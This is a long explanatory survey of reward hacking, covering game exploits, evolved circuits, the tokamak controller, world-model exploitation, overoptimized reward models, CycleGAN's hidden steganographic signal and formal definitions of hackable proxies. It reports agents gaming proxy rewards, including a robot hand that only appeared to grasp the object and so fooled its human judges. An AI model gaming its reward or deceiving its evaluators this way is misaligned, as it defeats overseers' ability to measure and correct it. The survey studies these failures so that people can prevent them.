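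The StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds exploited a gap between the researchers' code, which controlled the units only within a certain area, and the game's own, fairly capable player, which took over outside it and won battles for the agents' side. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in early experiments without reward shaping. So rewarding only wins, which would have stopped the shield farming, didn't prevent this exploit.

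A team at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, first by imitating human players in online videos and then by reinforcement learning. The agent earned rewards for obtaining items such as a crafting table, which a player needs to make tools. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward program checked what the game displayed instead of what had happened, so it counted these ghost items as real. The agent learned to produce a ghost crafting table, but without a real one it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe.

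Ghost crafting earned less proxy reward overall than making a real table would have, since a real table would have led to many more rewards later. The agent got stuck on ghost crafting because its reward came sooner. An agent that started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games, when players make tables and simple tools, did not get stuck this way. The researchers think it could already do enough real crafting to reach the later rewards.

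One task in the game NetHack is to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with the reward for reaching the Oracle and an additional reward based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. The agent learned to complete the task without leaving the first level, because the reward program checked only whether a neighbouring character looked like the Oracle. It looked for a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. A hallucinating player sees every monster as a randomly chosen other one. After eating the mold, the agent stood next to a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. According to Dharna and colleagues, 40% of the agent's attempts were counted as successes, a rate no earlier method had come close to.

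An agent trained on the task's own reward alone did not find this trick. *Motif* therefore calls it "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to good behaviour alone lead to bad behaviour together. The term slightly understates the flaw in the original reward. Its check was always faulty, but an agent could exploit it only after surviving for thousands of turns, and the additional reward gave the agent the skills to survive that long. An environment that has produced no exploits so far may still have flaws that a more capable agent would exploit.

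### Whether these are only simulator bugs

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designers' false assumption about the system the agent would act on, rather than the bug itself. They note that people can make false assumptions about any system, so the problem isn't limited to simulators, even though the real world has no collision errors and nobody can overflow the force on a real aircraft. They give the example of a program that manages traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. Designers may make such an assumption consciously, but more often it involves a detail that never occurred to anyone.

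In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a real board of transistors and programmable switches. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to see whether evolution would use some physical property that engineers ignore. The score rewarded a strong output, a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second and a steady rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed because the scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the target wave, and the signals were steady enough over that time.

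So the scoring was at fault as well as the environment. A longer sample might have exposed the problem with the circuit, but it would not have shown Bird and Layzell that the computers in the room were affecting their experiment. Adrian Thompson was similarly surprised by a circuit he evolved to tell two frequencies apart. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of one particular chip. Its performance got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

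The second case is a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an agent to control the coils, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview that it did this with coils meant for a different purpose. Using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Every engineer there knew this, but nobody had included it in the reward. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy and asked the team not to use it again. The team took those coils out of the agent's control and retrained it, and the new controller also kept the plasma stable.

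Krakovna and colleagues are right about the general problem, but the objection has some merit. Twitching for free energy, vibrating through the floor and overflowing a number are impossible outside a computer. A robot that had learned only these tricks would be useless in reality, though probably not dangerous. But the kind of mistake made with the tokamak, where the designers left out something that everyone in their field takes for granted, does carry over to reality. A real machine that breaks can't simply be restarted like a simulated one.

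Patching exploits one at a time can also take a long time. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The first search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected the model to forbid this, but the next search broke another physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

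### Varying the simulator

The vibrating soft robots can be described as either kind of failure. In the simulator they score well, so the fault is in what the designers specified. On a real floor they would go nowhere, which looks like a failure to generalise from one environment to another. Domain randomisation treats the problem in the second way. Instead of training in one simulator, designers train in many versions of it, with different friction, weights, delays and so on, in the hope that reality will look to the agent like one more version. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return:

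$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[G(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the settings of one version, $p$ for the range of settings the designers chose and $G(\pi, \xi)$ for the return the policy gets there. A trick that needs one exact setting will fail in most versions and bring down the average. If the soft robots had met a different time step in each trial, for example, sinking into the floor would have paid off only in some of them.

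Averaging doesn't help, however, if the exploit scores highly enough when it works. Each Q\*bert game began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, to vary the start. The best network's scoring bug was sensitive to this and failed in 22 of 30 test games, but the network scored so highly in the other eight that its average was about 263,000, roughly eleven times the earlier record. A method that maximises average score would still select the bug over the best play without it known at the time. Designers could limit this by capping the score of any one game, or by judging a policy by its worst games instead of its average.

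Randomisation also has no effect on a flaw that all the versions share. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, the number and shape of the boxes, the size of the teams and everyone's starting positions. Box surfing still appeared, because agents in every version could push themselves along without touching the ground. Variation even seems to have helped the agents find it. All the set-ups with random walls reached the sixth stage, while those without walls stopped at the second or fourth, which come before surfing. Randomisation would have removed the exploit only if the designers had varied the rule that allowed it, and someone who suspects that rule can correct it directly.

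Domain randomisation is therefore better suited to quantities designers know they can't measure exactly, such as the friction of a floor, than to gaps they haven't thought of. The surest way to find those gaps is to test on the real task. In the work by Cully's team, a damaged real robot tried out promising gaits from simulation and in under two minutes found one that worked. A gait that relied on an error in the simulator would have failed at its first trial. This doesn't work for a tokamak, because the first trial may break the machine.

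### Exploit or discovery

Exploits and discoveries are both surprising, so surprise doesn't distinguish them. When AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. Players learn to use it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly with overbets, which are bets much larger than the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls bets of around $10,000 into pots of only $100 or $200. Good players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players.

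Three tests seem more promising than whether a behaviour is surprising: whether it fits what the designers intended, whether it works in the real task, and whether people who know the task approve of it once they understand it. The table shows the results of these tests for four cases.

| Case | Fits the designers' intention | Works in the real task | Approved once explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes, they wanted to win at Go | Yes | Yes, players have learned from it |
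| Libratus's overbets | Yes, they wanted to win at poker | Yes, against professionals | Yes, professionals now use them more |
| Box surfing | Partly, they wanted inventive play | No, real boxes don't move this way | Mixed |
| Tokamak coils | Partly, the plasma was stable | Yes, on the real reactor | No, because of the strain |

Whether the designers intended a behavior is a weaker test than it looks. Nobody at DeepMind had Move 37 in mind, so the test has to be whether they wanted the result, not whether they foresaw the method. But a test based only on results would also pass the tokamak controller, which kept the plasma stable, even though the physicists also wanted an intact reactor and had never needed to say so. This problem hardly arises in Go, because the rules fully define winning and a legal move can't damage anything the players care about.

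Testing whether a behaviour works in the real task is more objective. This test easily separates Move 37 from the hallucinated Oracle, and it rules out every trick that depends on faulty physics. In games like Go and poker, though, behaviours pass almost automatically, since a computer can reproduce the rules exactly. The result also depends on what the real task is. Box surfing is worthless if Baker and colleagues wanted agents that could play hide-and-seek in a real room, but it is one of their best results if they wanted to see how far competition would drive invention in a world with its own rules. Their paper counts surfing as one of the six strategies that show how inventive the agents are, and later lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not predicted it.

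Of the three tests, only approval gives the right answer for the tokamak. The controller's strategy was new and worked on the real machine, but people who understood the machine rejected it because they could see which coils it was using and knew what that would do to the reactor. Approval is also the hardest test to automate, because it needs someone who knows the costs that the reward leaves out and looks at the behaviour as well as the score. It can also take time, since a Go player asked about Move 37 right after AlphaGo played it might well have called it a bug.

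## Exploiting learned simulators and learned judges

People wrote nearly all the simulators and reward functions described so far by hand, but a neural network can also do either job. A world model is a network trained to predict how an environment responds, so that an agent can practise inside it. A reward model is a network trained to predict human or other judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward.

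A programmer can look for a bug in a hand-written simulator and correct it. A network's errors are harder to find because it learned from examples and has no written rules to check. It is usually accurate on situations like those in its training data and unreliable elsewhere. These errors matter more because agents don't run into them only by chance. Training pushes an agent towards situations that score highly, whether they are good or the network overrates them.

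### Learning Doom inside a neural network

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a small part of the shooting game Doom without letting it play the actual game during training. Monsters across the room throw fireballs that the agent has to dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

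The researchers first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random, and used the recordings to train two networks. One compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers. The other takes those numbers, the player's action and its memory of earlier frames, and predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. This second network can stand in for the game by using each prediction as the next frame. A third network, called the controller, chooses the player's actions. It has 1,088 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.7 million in the predicting network, and an evolutionary algorithm tuned them to make the player survive as long as possible in this simulated game.

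In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller could make it disappear by moving, which isn't possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the predicting network's memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

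Their remedy was to make the model more random. The predicting network gives a set of possible next frames with probabilities, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes these probabilities by raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a fireball a 10% chance of forming. A temperature of 1 leaves that chance unchanged, 0.5 lowers it to about 1%, and 0.1 lowers it to about one in 3.5 billion. A temperature of 1.15 raises it to 13%. A higher temperature also adds more noise to each predicted frame, so the agent can't rely on a precise movement having a precise effect.

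The table gives the average scores at five temperatures, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent was almost perfect inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. Exploitation doesn't fully explain this, because at 0.1 the monsters in the model never fired whatever the agent did, leaving it nothing to exploit or learn. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent beat the best score on a public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30, the model was too hard for the agent to learn as much.

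Scores inside the model fall as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to choose the best temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by testing the agents in the real game.

### Penalties and patches

Raising the temperature adds noise everywhere, even where the model is accurate. A later remedy targets the places where it is likely to be wrong. Designers train several world models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. Where the recordings are plentiful, the models should learn much the same thing. Where there are few or none, each has to guess, and their guesses tend to differ. The agent then receives

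$$\tilde r(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward the models predict for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ measures how much their predictions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose five models predict rewards of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for a familiar move, and 5, 6, 8, 12 and 40 for a strange one. The strange move has the higher average, 14.2 against 10, because one model badly overrates it. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the predictions and $\lambda$ is 1, the familiar move is worth about 9.4 after the penalty and the strange one about 1.1. The penalty doesn't have to discourage ordinary risk. If it measures disagreement about the odds, it is zero for a coin toss that all five models give even odds.

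However, the penalty can fail to catch a mistake that all the models share because they were trained on the same data. If no recording shows a certain kind of fireball, all five may confidently predict that it never appears. A large penalty also limits the agent to staying close to what the recordings already show. Ha and Schmidhuber had noted that PILCO, an earlier method with uncertainty estimates, reduced the exploitation of learned simulators but did not fully prevent it.

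New data from the real environment can correct a shared mistake. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, used exploits to decide which data to collect. They trained robot policies entirely inside world models that had learned from recordings of real robots. In the hardest task, a humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Reinforcement learning found policies that got high returns by exploiting errors in the world model or the reward model. The researchers ran those policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model further on the recordings. They also explored the models through virtual-reality headsets, looking for badly modelled situations.

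The humanoid needed seven rounds of this, which supplied 4.4 of its 20.9 hours of training data. So exploitation was still a practical problem in 2026, even with a world model of 1.4 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as Ha and Schmidhuber used. The method also requires a task where a failed trial has only minor consequences, which rules out machines like the tokamak.

*HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same failure in robot policies that learn from imagined videos. It adds a separate network that scores how hallucinated each video seems, and uses the score to reduce the effect of the video model's errors on the policy. This network is also a learned judge, so it may misjudge some videos.

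*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether any world model could be free of the problem. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the model and reality rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large, continuous range of policies. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as they rank in reality, or that give them all the same return.

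The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a model counts as exploitable even if it only ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't show that training will find those policies or that the mistake will have serious consequences. The paper therefore gives a looser definition too, and works out how far ahead an agent can plan before exploitation in that sense becomes possible. Limiting planning makes sense because the model predicts each frame from the one before, so errors can build up.

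World models can also exploit the rewards they are trained on. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) looks at world models trained by reinforcement learning, with automatic metrics scoring the videos they generate. Some videos got high scores although they didn't show the robot completing its task.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but easy to see which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into a reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to every moment of a clip, and the total for each clip determines the predicted probability that the person prefers it:

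$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(1)}}{e^{\hat r(1)} + e^{\hat r(2)}}$$

where $\hat r(1)$ and $\hat r(2)$ are the two totals. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Meanwhile the agent trains on the predicted rewards, and people compare clips of its latest behaviour.

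A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and used the disagreement between them to choose which clips to show people, rather than penalising it. They reasoned that a comparison is most useful where the models differ. In some tasks this worked less well than choosing clips at random.

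They also tested what happens if all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program made the comparisons in this test using the game's true score, so the judgments were correct. The error arose because the reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and did not generalise to the better play that followed. Fresh comparisons throughout training largely prevent this, because the judge then sees the odd behaviour and marks it down.

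New comparisons don't help if the judge is wrong. In another experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The people judging saw a flat picture from one viewpoint and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. Clips in which the hand covered the object won comparisons, so training made them more common. This didn't require any intention to deceive, although OpenAI describes the policy as tricking its evaluators.

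More comparisons from the same camera would only have strengthened the behaviour. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The endless rally was a generalisation failure because its true score would have been low, while the hovering hand is closer to a specification failure because the people whose judgment defined the task approved of it.

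### How far to trust a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is trained increasingly hard on a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons between answers, labelled by the gold model. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

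The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other way is reinforcement learning. For both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions called the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score follows

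$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first term makes the score rise and the second eventually pulls it down. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

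Noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Such noise would never make the gold score fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

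One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was one about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Single questions don't follow the curve neatly. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge, so the gold model's scores for riddles are evidently imperfect too.

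Larger proxies and more comparisons gave a higher gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They add that their curve only captures errors in predicting the labels and leaves out cases where the labels themselves are wrong, such as the robot hand.

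Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of decline still occurs, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits it well.

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

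$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designers allow. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the designers are wasting some of their data. If it is much larger, the extra optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm.

They tested the effect of $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion adjustable numbers and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results clearly rule out a gain proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They are less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly in either case. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

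It therefore takes a lot of extra data to make a reward model safe to optimise. Designers can also combine several reward models and trust them less where they disagree, as with world models. Aouad and colleagues report that such methods reduce the damage, but Eisenstein and others, whom they cite, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### A photograph hidden in a map

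A network can also exploit another network that is training alongside it. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without being shown which photograph belongs to which map. It trains a network $F$ that turns photographs into maps and a network $G$ that turns maps into photographs. As in any generative adversarial network, discriminators push the results to look realistic. To make the map match the photograph, CycleGAN adds a reconstruction test. When $G$ turns the map back into a photograph, the result should be the same as the original, so training minimises the difference

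$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

for each photograph $x$. The designers hoped that $F$ would pass the test by drawing the right roads and buildings.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed photographs were too accurate. Many different photographs fit the same street map, so the map can't normally record all their details. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, yet the reconstruction showed the dots in exactly the right places. $F$ had encoded such details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels of the map, which became visible when the researchers increased the contrast.

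They added noise to the maps to find out where the information was. Fine-grained noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth, blotchy noise had little effect. So $G$ relied mostly on the hidden signal, and much less on the visible roads and buildings.

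The trick worked on photographs outside the training set, so it was not a failure to generalise. The reconstruction test did not require the information to be visible.

Chu and colleagues then attacked $G$ directly. They chose a target photograph $x^*$, took an unrelated map $y$, and changed its pixels little by little to minimise $\lVert G(y) - x^* \rVert$. With almost any starting map, a change too small to see was enough to make $G$ produce the target. Attackers use the same method to make adversarial examples for image classifiers, as a later section explains.

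The attack and the reconstruction test have almost the same formula. In both, the aim is to find a map that makes $G$ output a particular photograph, but the attack adjusts one map at a time, while training adjusts $F$, which produces the maps. Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on $G$, with $F$ learning to generate the adversarial maps.

In an ordinary attack, the target network is either fixed or trained to resist. Here both $F$ and $G$ are rewarded for good reconstructions, so training makes $G$ more sensitive to the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to fool $G$ shrank during training. They suggest giving the map an extra, invisible channel where $F$ could store the missing details. That should reduce the need to hide them in the visible map, but it would not by itself make the map more accurate.

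## When maximising a proxy reward harms the real objective

Researchers found most of the exploits described so far one at a time, after training had gone wrong. A more general question is whether any proxy reward is safe to maximise, however the agent does so. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. The condition for an exploitable world model is the same, with the model in place of the proxy.

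### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table gives the rewards in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The missing room is worth no more than either of the others |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic (1) to the bedroom and kitchen (0), which are really worth 2 |
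| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Cleaning more rooms is always better |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (2) to the kitchen (1), which is really worth more, 3 against 2.5 |

A designer can leave a room out of the proxy reward or ignore differences between rooms without harm, but only for certain reward values.

The two safe proxies are also safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable, because it can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0.

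### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A proxy reward is unhackable if increasing its return never reduces the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, when the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

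The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is an arrow showing the direction in which the return rises fastest. Let $t$ be the arrow for the true reward and $p$ the arrow for the proxy, both scaled to length 1. An agent whose policy has some randomness everywhere can shift its visit counts slightly in any possible direction, including $p - t$. This changes the two returns in proportion to

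$$p\cdot(p-t) = 1 - p\cdot t \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\cdot(p-t) = p\cdot t - 1$$

Unless the arrows $p$ and $t$ point the same way, $p\cdot t$ is less than 1, so the proxy return rises and the true return falls. If they point the same way, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking unchanged because it adds the same total to every policy's return.

The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, because the agent can still change its policy slightly in every direction.

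If the list of policies is finite, however, there are gaps between the points, so the designer can turn the true reward's arrow until two policies tie without reversing the order of any pair. This gives an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this result by showing that it fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on one line. It also shows that world models have no such guarantee, even for a finite list. For rewards, the guarantee has limited practical use, since a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell how far to turn its arrow.

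Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, however small the difference between the policies and however unlikely training is to find them. A proxy can also be hackable because it undervalues some behaviour. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though the robot would never do that. Hackability is therefore "far from a guarantee of hacking", and experiments are needed to find out how often training does harm.

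### How often the true reward falls

A few months earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had made a first systematic attempt to study the problem. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave too little weight to part of the real objective, some measured a different quantity from the real objective, and one covered only part of the road. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tests they instead changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

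As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. The fall was abrupt for four of these, including three in the traffic simulator. In one of those three, the true objective was short journeys and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed while the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

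An abrupt fall is hard to predict from smaller models. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, each detector they reported did worse than guessing or only a little better.

Two of the five falls in true reward depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the COVID-19 task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see the need. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who can't afford the extra insulin, but a hospital might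 well consider the result a success.

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more, so the true reward rose with the proxy. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.

Nine hand-made proxies are too few to show how common such falls are. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and made proxies by blending a true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The percentage depends on how the rewards were blended, so it can't be applied to real tasks, but it suggests that the pattern is neither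 rare nor inevitable.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain how a proxy can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a cleaning robot removes an amount $x$ of dirt and hides an amount $y$. Its true reward is $2x - y$ and its proxy is $2x + y$. The direction that increases the proxy fastest adds 2 to $x$ for every 1 it adds to $y$, so each such step raises the true reward by 3. Eventually $x$ reaches its limit, perhaps because the bin is full. After that only $y$ can grow, and each unit of $y$ adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward. Stopping at the limit would avoid this loss, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably does so.

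### Proxies that work only for ordinary behaviour

Designers choose proxies that correlate with the true objective under the behaviour they expect. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this, starting from a reference policy such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

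This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, and it specifies how bad the result has to be. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds are correlated with shorter journey times. But ordinary drivers rarely stop permanently on a slip road, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if one did.

If the agent stays close to the reference policy, the correlation gives a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the agent's gains over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

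$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To see why, split the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and an error. Under the reference policy the error averages zero. An agent can profit from the error only by visiting different states or taking different actions, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) limits how much it can gain that way. It is the average, over the agent's own visits, of

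$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of time that the agent and the reference policy spend taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the slip road. If the agent spends 2% there and is otherwise unchanged, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01. At 20% it is about 3.6. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain would have to exceed 0.06 standard deviations in the first case and 1.1 in the second before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

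Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy return, based on $\chi^2$ and applied to the states the agent visits. The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions instead. Small changes in action can add up over a long task. In the insulin simulator, the agent chooses a dose every five minutes. If it gives slightly less each time, each decision looks much like the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on states visited increases with this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a guarantee like the one above. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

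They tested this on three of the four tasks from Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | COVID-19 | Insulin | Tomatoes |
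|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
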